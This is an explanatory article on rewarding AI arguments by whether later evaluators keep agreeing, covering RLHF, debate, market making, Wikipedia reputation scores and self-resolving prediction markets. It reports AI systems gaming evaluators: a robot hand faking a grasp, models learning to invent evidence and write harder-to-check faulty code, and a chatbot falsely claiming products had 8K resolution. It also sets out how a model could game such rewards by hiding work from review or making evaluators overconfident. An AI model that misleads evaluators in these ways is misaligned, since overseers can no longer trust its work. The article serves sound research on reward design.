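# Rewarding AI arguments by whether later evaluators keep agreeing with them

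## How AI systems are trained on judgements of their arguments

A durability reward is a training reward that depends on whether later evaluators still agree with an AI system's claim or argument. It is meant to address a weakness in current practice, which rewards the system as soon as it convinces a judge, even if the judge now believes something false.

Developers currently train AI systems on judgements using reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In the board game Go, the rules determine the reward, because every game ends in a win or a loss. There are no such rules for scoring how fair a summary is or how safe a program is, so developers derive the reward from a verdict, which is an evaluator's judgement recorded as yes, no or a probability.

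*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a model on human judgements with very little human time. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred, taking three to five seconds per choice. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices. It assigns a number to every moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to A for the first clip and B for the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the predictor until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, while the model learns to maximise the predicted reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*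 (2017) describes the best-known demonstration, in which a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, made in less than an hour of the evaluator's time. The model practised for about 70 simulated hours.

This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When another AI model gives the verdicts, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model for eight independent verdicts on each solution to a mathematics problem. The reward was the fraction that approved, so six approvals gave a reward of 0.75. In a companion post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two members of the same Google DeepMind team, explain that AI judges are appealing because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments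 that language models process), and people cannot read at that rate.

### Approval and truth

These calculations don't measure whether an argument is true. A model gets more reward by making approval more likely, which it can do by being right or by looking right. On easy tasks the judge spots the errors, so answers that look right mostly are right. On hard tasks the judge can miss errors, so wrong answers may also win approval. OpenAI reported an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. Evaluators had approved positions that looked like a grasp, and training made those positions more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let the evaluators judge depth.

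The general name for this is reward hacking. Training uses a proxy reward in place of the true objective, which nobody can measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as training that shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the proxy and the true objective tend to rise together. Further training pressure then drives the model towards kinds of output the evaluator has rarely seen, where superficial features such as length, confidence and tidy formatting can determine the score.

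When Kenton and colleagues trained a single model against a weaker judge, its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They could see this because they knew the correct answers to the mathematics problems but did not use them in the training reward.

People can also be misled in this way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write programs and had ten engineering and computer science students judge the results. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. An earlier pilot had shown that evaluators write only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this in training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the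 programs were hardly more often correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. In a parallel experiment on reading comprehension, the model argued for its answers and evaluators had three minutes to judge them. Under one of the two reward schemes, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence.

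These models were small by present standards. Nobody instructed them to mislead, which makes the result a problem for any scheme that rewards models for winning approval. Wrong approvals also do more damage in training than wrong rejections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a wrong rejection only withholds reward from good work, while a wrong approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

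### Debate and consultancy

One remedy is to have a second AI help the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other, and illustrated the game with a question about where to go on vacation.

Both agents see the question and state an answer. Alice chooses Alaska and Bob chooses Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At the end, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning. (In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, a solution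 that earns Alice 0.75 earns Bob, the critic, the remaining 0.25.) Since people cannot judge every debate that training requires, Irving and colleagues suggested using a reward predictor of the 2017 kind to judge most of them. After training, the agents need not debate. The user gets only an opening answer, from a model trained in debates where an opponent could point out flaws in its answers.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A counting problem shows why that might hold. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a billion. The rules require Alice to give the count for each half of the range as well. If the total is false, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is also false. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice must split that half in the same way,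 and the process repeats. Alice has to tell a further lie at each step to defend the original figure, and after about thirty rounds the dispute comes down to whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without help.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both players play perfectly, a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single submitted answer, with no opponent to attack it, can settle only questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues offered this result as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

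It also reported one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it did not. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not forge them. This limits how far the result applies to arguments in words, which can include false statements.

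Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge with no opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on questions about short stories that the AI systems could read and the judges could not. The consultant argued for the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the rest, and the judge could question it. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping those most likely to convince the judge. This made AI judges more accurate when they watched debates and less accurate when they heard from a consultant.

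Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen may make consultancy look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chose. This is also closer to ordinary RLHF and RLAIF, where the judge sees only the work the model submits.

How well debate has worked depends a good deal on who is judging. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw in an opponent's argument is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. In experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate gave weaker AI judges no gain comparable to human judges' in most settings and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

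### Paying after the verdict

Debate and consultancy both set the reward when the judge rules. If someone finds an error a month later, neither protocol has a step for revising the reward, and by then training has already made that sort of argument more likely.

Extra scrutiny does find errors that a first look misses, as the study by Wen and colleagues shows. The researchers needed to know when their hurried evaluators were wrong. For the reading questions, they took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. For the programs, they used sets of about 34 tests each, also written by people under no time pressure. This slower work caught the errors that evaluators missed when they had only three or ten minutes. If the reward had been withheld until the slower work was done, the model would not have been rewarded for those errors.

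Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models on a delayed judgement of this sort, and their method is the closest published one to the durability reward. Their chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the product details. In one version, a simulated shopper rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. Ratings rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models on offer had 8K resolution, when none did. In the other version, the shopper rated the chatbot only after learning how the purchase had turned out. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no 8K set was available. A language model simulated both the shoppers and the outcomes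 during training, but a later study with human participants found the same advantage for delayed ratings.

The shopper ends up with a television to look at, but someone who re-examines an argument often has only more time, perhaps more information, and a record of what other people concluded. Their continued agreement may mean that the claim is true, or it may reflect lock-in, where a belief persists because the process that would correct it has stopped working. The central question about the durability reward is whether it encourages true claims or lock-in.

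The scheme combines several related proposals. No published training run appears to have used exactly this combination, so the case for and against it has to draw on similar schemes, theory and experiments about judgement. Some of the similar schemes come from economics. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a way to pay forecasters on questions whose answers nobody can check, based on how close they come to the forecast of a participant with access to more information. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) analyses a chain of reviewers in which the first reviewer's bonus depends on whether the first and last reports agree. In AI safety, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training a model to predict what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. One reader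 welcomed the simplicity of looking for the point at which the person stops changing their mind, but cautioned that the person can settle on a wrong answer.

Suppose an AI system rewrites the part of a web service that checks passwords, and submits the change with an argument that it introduces no security flaw. The first evaluator, a busy engineer, reads the argument, runs a few tests and accepts the change. Over the next six months, three other engineers look at the same code, one during an audit, one while fixing an unrelated bug and one on taking over the project, and all agree that it is safe. Ordinary training would have rewarded the system in full on the first day, whereas a durability reward waits for the three later verdicts. If the later engineers each worked through the code afresh, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the change is sound. But if they each saw the earlier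 approvals, reread the same persuasive argument and moved on, the password check may contain a flaw that nobody has looked for since the first day, and the system still receives the same reward.

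## How a reward for lasting agreement is computed

A durability reward converts the later engineers' opinions of the password change into a single number. Before writing a formula, a designer has to decide who the later evaluators are, what they see, when the reward is given, what counts as agreement, and how to score a claim that nobody examines again.

The later evaluators can be people or AI models. They can know more than the first evaluator, such as an auditor with a week and a set of attack tools, or they can simply come later, such as a colleague who opens the file to fix something else. The designer also decides what to show them. At one extreme, blind re-evaluation, the auditor sees the code and the claim that it is safe, but not the AI system's argument or anyone's verdict. At the other extreme, the auditor also sees the argument, every verdict so far and all the objections raised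 since.

Verdicts without the reasons behind them can lead to worse decisions. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give the example of someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. An adviser knows that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy, and that boiling removes the toxins. If the adviser can share only the first two facts, the safest course is to mention only the toxins, and the person eats rice. With all three facts, the person would eat boiled legumes, the best option. Similarly, an engineer who hears only that the auditor approved the password check doesn't learn that the approval assumed a particular version of the encryption library.

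The developer can assign the reward on a fixed date or after a fixed number of later verdicts. A longer wait allows more scrutiny but slows training, and by the time the last verdict arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the argument. The developer can avoid the wait by simulating what happens later, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers.

Agreement can mean an explicit yes, a probability close to the original one, or the absence of an objection. The last is the weakest sense. For example, an engineer who edits the line above a password check and leaves the check unchanged has agreed with it only by not objecting.

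### Three formulas

Suppose the AI system puts the probability that its change is safe at 0.95, and the first engineer accepts the change with a probability of 0.9. The auditor later gives 0.9, and the engineer fixing the unrelated bug gives 0.8. Suppose the engineer who takes over the project then notices that the code accepts an empty password under certain settings, and gives 0.3.

Count a probability above 0.5 as a yes. Let v be 1 for each later evaluator who says yes and 0 for each who says no, let n be the number of later evaluators, let p be the system's stated probability, and let q be the last evaluator's. Three simple rewards are:

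- Survival of every later check: v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ. Here this is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.
- Share of later evaluators who agree: (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n. Here this is 2/3, or 0.67.
- Closeness to the last evaluator's probability: 1 − (p − q)². Here this is 1 − 0.65², or 0.58.

Other histories give other rewards:

| Later probabilities, in order | Survival | Share | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
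| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.998 |
| nobody looks again | 1 | undefined | 0.998 |

When the auditor objects and the two later engineers do not, the engineers may have read the objection and found it mistaken, or they may never have heard of it. In both cases, the system gets no reward under survival and almost the full reward under closeness.

The number of checks also affects the reward. Suppose each later engineer wrongly rejects sound code 10% of the time and catches a real flaw 40% of the time, and that their verdicts are independent. Sound code then survives three checks 73% of the time, and flawed code 22%. With ten checks, those rates fall to 35% and 0.6%. More checks therefore make survival better evidence that code is sound, but much more sound code fails. The expected share of engineers who approve the code stays at 0.9 for sound code and 0.6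 for flawed code, and extra checks only make that share less noisy.

Rewarding closeness has the advantage that a system can earn the full reward by admitting a flaw. If it had put the probability of safety at 0.3, it would have scored 1 when the new owner found the problem. Because the error is squared, the system does best on average by stating the probability it expects the last evaluator to give. If it thinks 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely, it should say 0.6. This number is a forecast of the last evaluator's opinion, so it tracks the truth only as well as that opinion does. Self-resolving prediction markets pay in much the same way.

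### Claims that nobody examines again

If nobody opens the file for six months, there is no later verdict to contradict the first one. The survival formula gives the system the same reward as three careful approvals would, because a product with no factors equals 1. The share formula divides zero by zero, so a programmer has to pick a value. Under the closeness formula, the first engineer is also the last evaluator, so the reward is the ordinary one that a durability reward is supposed to improve on.

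A model could therefore raise its reward without doing better work, for instance by putting its changes in rarely opened files or by writing code that is tedious to reread. Giving no reward for unexamined claims removes this incentive, but it also withholds reward from sound work in files that people seldom open. The developer could instead send a random sample of claims to later evaluators and train only on those. With a sample of one claim in twenty, only 5% of the work produces a reward. If the model cannot tell which claims will be sampled, it gains nothing by avoiding attention, although it can still gain by making flaws harder to find.

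### Paying for improvement

All three formulas can give a system a high reward for a claim that everyone already believed. An alternative is to score an argument by how much closer it moved the previous estimate to the final estimate.

Suppose the first engineer would have put the chance that the change is safe at 0.6 before reading the argument, and puts it at 0.9 afterwards. If the final estimate is f, the argument scores (0.6 − f)² − (0.9 − f)², which is the old squared error minus the new one. If the final estimate is also 0.9, the argument scores 0.09. If the new owner's discovery lowers the estimate to 0.3 and it stays there, the argument scores 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 and the discovery scores 0.36. The two scores add up to 0.09, the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.3. The intermediate estimates cancel out, so nobody can increase the total by pushing the estimate back and forth.

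Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why the judging has to wait for the final estimate. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows a striking fact that would raise this estimate to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. They measure the buyer's accuracy by the logarithm of the probability the buyer gave to the actual outcome. Averaged over both possible outcomes, the striking fact alone appears to be worth 0.31 when the buyer hears it, while the fact with its context appears to be worth only 0.04. A seller who is paid immediately therefore has a reason to leave out the context. If the buyer waits to learn both and then values each using the final 20% estimate, the striking fact is worth −0.05 and the context 0.09.

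Their proposed training scheme runs copies of the same model in turn. Each copy adds a piece of information or stays silent, and the process stops when the next copy expects to lose by speaking. The evaluator then values each contribution in light of all of them. The number of copies has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to get a larger total reward. They prove that, with perfect play, the prospect of correction is enough to make the first copy give the most valuable argument that no later copy could profitably add to, so all the later copies stay silent.

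It can also keep a true argument from being made. In a counterexample of their own, a true claim meets a refutation that carries little penalty, while answering the refutation carries a penalty of 100, far more than the answer is worth. The first copy predicts this and doesn't make the claim. The same could happen with a sound password change if anyone can raise a plausible worry in one sentence but settling it requires a month of formal verification.

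### Market making

The procedure in *AI safety via market making* would spare users the wait for later evaluators. It involves a person and two models, which the proposal labels M and Adv and which are easier to follow as the predictor and the adversary. For the password change, the procedure might run like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the engineer will call the change safe at the end of the procedure. It says 0.9.
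2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to shift this estimate the most. It points out the empty-password case, and the predictor's new estimate is 0.3.
3. The adversary tries again. It shows that the server rejects empty passwords before they reach this code, and the estimate rises to 0.8.
4. The exchange continues until further arguments stop changing the estimate. The engineer then reads all the arguments and gives a final verdict.

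Training scores each of the predictor's estimates against the engineer's final verdict and rewards the adversary for the size of the shifts it causes. Afterwards the developer discards the adversary and keeps the predictor. Given a new change, the predictor should immediately output the probability that an engineer would reach after hearing every relevant argument. This method uses the closeness reward described earlier, but the adversary replaces the six months of later evaluators.

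The name comes from a comparison with prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who can also make the event more or less likely profits most by pushing its true probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price stays stable while such traders are active, it must already reflect anything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme, arguments take the place of the traders' actions, and a prediction that has settled reflects even arguments that nobody has made yet.

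The adversary's reward resembles an older proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", to pay an untrustworthy informant whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this was unworkable, because an informant who plans ahead can split the information into tiny pieces to collect more money. Any reward based only on how much an estimate moves has a similar weakness. If evidence takes an estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, the total movement is 1.2, although the estimate ends only 0.4 from where it began. Hubinger therefore requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each acts only to improve its score on the current step, and proposes extra checks during training to enforce this.

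Training may not settle on a stable prediction. Once the predictor gives the final answer straight away, the adversary gets no reward. It could get more by varying its arguments at random, so that the predictor cannot tell which ones the engineer will hear.

A settled prediction can still be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that there could be "deceptive equilibria", in which false arguments convince the person more than true ones. For example, the engineer may have heard the correct objection but found a misleading reply to it more convincing. Hubinger hopes to reduce this risk by letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and expose their lies, but this helps only with lies that the questioning can catch.

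A reader's reply to the proposal pointed out another limit. In market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, while the judge of a debate only has to recognise which of two arguments is better. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can find a false step in about ten rounds, but market making needs about a thousand arguments because the person has no reason to trust a subtotal from the adversary.

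Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the exchange with language models, but without the training. The same model played both parts. It gave a judgement with a probability, wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and then judged again in light of the argument. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared each model's first and last judgements on five sets of questions with known answers, covering common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and ethics.

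The results for the sixteen models were mixed. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. On the questions about misconceptions, the GPT models gained 2.7 points and the Llama models gained 5.0, but on the questions about justice they lost 1.0 and 0.9 respectively. One mid-sized Qwen model improved by 20 points on the justice questions. In 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, the last judgements were less accurate than the first. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefited most because they could use the arguments and still had many errors to correct.

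The experiment provides little evidence about whether convergence leads to truth. Its stopping rule counts the sequence 0.45, 0.55, 0.64 as settled, even though the answer changes from no to yes. The model also didn't have to predict a person's final belief, so the test measured whether hearing arguments improves a model's own answers. The researchers assumed that both sides took part in good faith, so they didn't test what a determined and deceptive adversary would do.

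### Edits that survive on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so researchers can compute a score for lasting agreement over millions of real contributions. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes a system in which authors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors undo them.

Their main measure is another score for improvement. It compares the article before an edit, the article after the edit, and some later version by another editor:

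quality = (distance from before to later − distance from after to later) / distance from before to after

The distance between two versions is roughly the number of words someone would have to add, delete, replace or move to turn one into the other. Suppose an author adds a paragraph of 100 words. If the later editor leaves it alone, the quality is (100 − 0)/100 = 1. If the editor deletes it, the quality is (0 − 100)/100 = −1. A replaced word counts as half, so if the editor improves the paragraph by rewriting it in 100 different words, the author still gets some credit, with a quality of (100 − 50)/100 = 0.5.

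Adler and de Alfaro applied this measure to the next three versions of the article, and gave separate credit for new text that was still there in any of the next ten. An editor's influence grew with the logarithm of their reputation. They chose the remaining settings by searching for the ones that best predicted survival on the Italian Wikipedia. Under the edit measure, those settings made a complete reversal lower an author's reputation by almost nine times as much as complete preservation raised it.

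Adler and de Alfaro then tested the system on the French Wikipedia, using 4.8 million versions of about 537,000 pages. Excluding edits by anonymous authors, 5.7% of edits were short-lived, meaning that other editors almost entirely undid them within a few versions. For authors with low reputation, the figure was 23.9%, and these authors made 32.2% of the short-lived edits. The comparison is fair because an author's reputation depended only on what happened before the edit, and the edit's survival only on what happened after it. However, counting an author's past edits worked nearly as well, since 21.6% of edits by authors with a low count were short-lived. They expected the edit count to fail as soon as anyone used it as a reward, because authors would make many pointless edits.

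Predicting survival is different from predicting quality, so seven volunteers also rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia. They judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad. Of the short-lived edits by everyone else, they judged only 16% bad and 68% good. Editors often remove good material, for example when they update an article as a news story develops. The published ratings cover only short-lived edits, so they do not show how much of the surviving text was wrong, which a developer would most need to know before rewarding survival.

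The system also counts leaving text unchanged as approving it. Adler and de Alfaro describe the quality of a long-lived contribution as "essentially proven", because every later editor of the page has voted for it by leaving it in place. Someone who corrects a date in the opening paragraph therefore also counts as endorsing a statistic near the end that they never read.

The original scheme was easy to game. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, describe a person with two accounts who uses one to delete an article and the other to restore it. Later editors build on the restored text, so the second account gains reputation, and the person can abandon the first. A person can also follow an edit with a series of small edits from fake accounts, which count as later evaluators who agree. By the time a real editor undoes the original edit, that edit is too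 old to affect its author's reputation.

Their main defence is to let an edit raise its author's reputation no higher than the lower of two other editors' reputations. These are the editors who wrote the earlier and later versions used for comparison. This cap makes fake accounts with no reputation useless as supporters. But if everyone starts at zero, the cap would prevent anyone from ever rising, so it no longer applies once an edit has gone long enough without negative feedback (one day in their test).

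Chatterjee and colleagues also limited the credit that authors could collect by splitting one edit into many large back-and-forth changes. They compared each step with the version immediately before it, so that the gains and losses cancel, as they do in the improvement score above. None of these measures made the predictions much worse. On 100,000 French articles, now including anonymous authors, the share of low-reputation edits that were short-lived fell from 31.7% to 31.5%, and low-reputation authors still accounted for 93.1% of short-lived edits.

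The proof that fake accounts cannot raise one another's reputations assumes that an editor with high reputation checks every article at least once in each waiting period. In *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration*, Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010) describe this as a requirement that the content have no "dark corner" hidden from the wider community. In a dark corner, a bad edit can outlast the waiting period because nobody has looked at it.

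By then the researchers had released the system as WikiTrust, a browser extension that coloured doubtful text orange. On six Wikipedias, editors reverted 43% to 58% of what low-reputation authors contributed, and those authors accounted for 77% to 96% of all reverted material. Many low-reputation authors were good contributors who had just arrived. The system had to give newcomers the lowest reputation because a vandal can always open a new account.

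WikiTrust did not show authors' reputations to anyone, because Adler and colleagues did not want to change the social experience of contributing. Its results therefore come from people who had little reason to try to raise their scores, whereas a model in training is optimized to do so.

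## When lasting agreement is evidence of truth

A claim that has survived six months of checks is more likely to be true only if true claims survive such checks more often than false ones do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(survives if true) / P(survives if false)

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the claim's survival is no evidence of whether it is true, however long the claim survives. This happens, for example, in an information cascade, where evaluators ignore their own evidence and repeat earlier verdicts.

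Suppose the password change is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and three engineers examine it independently. Each is right 70% of the time in either case. All three approve a sound change with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and a flawed one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Three approvals are therefore 12.7 times as likely if the change is sound, which raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 93%. Ten such approvals would raise it to 99.98%.

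That calculation assumes that every flaw is findable. Suppose instead that sound changes always survive, but a fifth of flawed changes contain a flaw that no engineer can find. Each engineer has a 40% chance of catching any other flaw. The probability that a surviving change is sound then behaves quite differently:

| Checks survived | If every flaw is findable | If a fifth are not |
|---|---|---|
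| 1 | 63% | 60% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% |

After ten checks, nearly all the flawed changes that remain have flaws no evaluator can find, so an eleventh check cannot remove them. In general, the odds that a surviving claim is true cannot exceed the starting odds divided by the share of false claims that no evaluator can fault. Here the limit is 1/0.2, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. Cutting the share from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the limit to 91%. If the share stayed at 0.2 but nine in ten changes were sound to begin with, the limit would be 98%.

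A developer cannot estimate this share from the verdicts alone, because a change with a flaw that evaluators cannot find gets the same verdicts as a sound one. The share can also grow during training if a model learns to produce faults that its evaluators' tests miss, like some of the faults in the study by Wen and colleagues.

### Why honest beliefs should sometimes move

A record with no reversals can be a bad sign. If an engineer who puts the chance of safety at 0.9 expected to put it at 0.95 after next month's audit, they would already have reason to say 0.95. A rational person's expected future belief therefore equals their present belief, which statisticians call the martingale property. The belief may well change, but the person can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

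Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this property to work out how much a belief should move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. For a rational person, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

In their example, someone will see two coin tosses and wants to know the chance of two heads. Their belief starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, as predicted.

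Suppose engineers give each of a hundred code changes a 0.9 probability of being safe, and an audit then settles whether each one is. If the ratings are right, about ninety will rise to 1 and ten will fall to 0. The average squared movement is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which equals the initial uncertainty. If all hundred changes survive, either the engineers underrated them or the audit missed about ten unsafe ones. An average survival reward well above 0.9 on claims like these is therefore a reason to inspect the checking process.

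Augenblick and Rabin show that a single history of beliefs can contain too much movement to be plausible for a rational person, but never too little. If a belief stays at 0.9 for six months, it may have stopped responding to evidence, or no strong evidence may have appeared. To tell these apart, a developer needs many claims, preferably including some whose truth can be established another way.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

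The most developed theory of paying for later agreement is the prediction market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues. For a question that nobody can check, such as whether a policy caused an improvement, it works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier reports and states a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
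3. The organiser uses the final report in place of the truth, and pays each forecaster for how much they improved on the previous report.
4. The last k forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too little new evidence arrives after their reports.

If the previous forecaster said q₀, the next says q and the final report is r, the payment to the second of them is

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

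Suppose someone raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. They gain 0.19 if the market ends at 0.9 and lose 0.40 if it ends at 0.3. The payment resembles the improvement score that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use, with the final report as the final estimate.

Srinivasan and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another.
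- They share a common prior. Before seeing their private evidence, they agree on the probability of the answer and on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes or no.
- Different evidence leads to different beliefs, so a forecaster can work out from a report what its author must have seen.
- The evidence is conditionally independent. Once the true answer is fixed, what one forecaster sees reveals nothing about what another sees.
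- Every forecaster's evidence is at least slightly informative, and no single piece is close to decisive.

#### The incentive to create certainty

A forecaster in this market wants to predict the final report, but can also influence it. Lemma 1 of the paper separates these effects by showing that a forecaster should expect the final report to equal their honest belief plus a distortion. If the forecaster lies and later forecasters believe the lie, the distortion pulls the final report towards the lie. If the forecaster is honest and believed, the distortion is zero, which is the martingale property again.

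However, matching reports score higher when both are confident. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the starting probability is 0.5 and a forecaster's evidence lowers it slightly, to 0.49. The next forecaster is also the last and has almost no evidence. For simplicity, the reward depends only on how well the two reports match, without subtracting the score of the earlier estimate. An honest report of 0.49 earns −0.693. A false report of 0.99, as if the forecaster had seen strong evidence, leads the last forecaster to report about 0.99 too and earns about −0.055.

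The closeness reward, 1 − (p − q)², has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI system has no idea whether its change is safe, so it puts the probability that it is at 0.5. A later engineer believes this and then runs a test that is right 70% of the time, which moves the engineer's estimate to 0.7 or 0.3. Either way, the system gets 0.96. If it had instead convinced the engineer that the probability was 0.99, the same test would have left the estimate at about 0.98 or higher, and the system would have gotten more than 0.999. The test hardly changes the estimate of someone who is nearly certain, so the system can make the engineer easier to predict by making them overconfident.

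Hiding the system's report from the last evaluator doesn't fully solve this. Without the system's evidence, the evaluator will tend to stay closer to the common prior, so the system gains by shifting its report toward that prior.

#### How much later evidence is enough

The distortion fades if the final evaluator has enough independent evidence that the first party cannot see. Suppose a system's evidence points to a flaw, so it puts the chance of safety at 0.3, but it persuades the evaluator that the chance is 0.7. If the evaluator learns nothing more, the final report is 0.7. After three independent tests, each right 70% of the time, the system should expect a final report of 0.56, and after ten, 0.41. As the number of tests grows, the expected report approaches 0.3.

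Theorem 1 gives a general limit on the size of the distortion when the evaluator has k such signals:

distortion ≤ ¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the lowest probability that any signal can have, whether the claim is true or false. The quantity 1 − δ measures how much the signals for true and false claims overlap, from 0 for signals that always tell them apart to 1 for useless ones. A yes-or-no test that is right 70% of the time has η = 0.3 and an overlap of 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.917. The limit is therefore 0.476 × 0.917^k, which falls by only about 8% with each new signal. Doing the same calculation for tests of different accuracy gives these numbers:

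| Accuracy of each test | Tests needed to hold the distortion under 0.05 | Under 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 149 |
| 70% | 26 | 45 |
| 80% | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 8 | 11 |

The theorem guarantees a worst-case limit, so the actual distortion may be smaller. With ten tests at 70%, the limit is 0.20, while the distortion in the example above was 0.11. Still, three later engineers of this quality are far too few for the guarantee to be useful, and better tests help much more than a few extra opinions.

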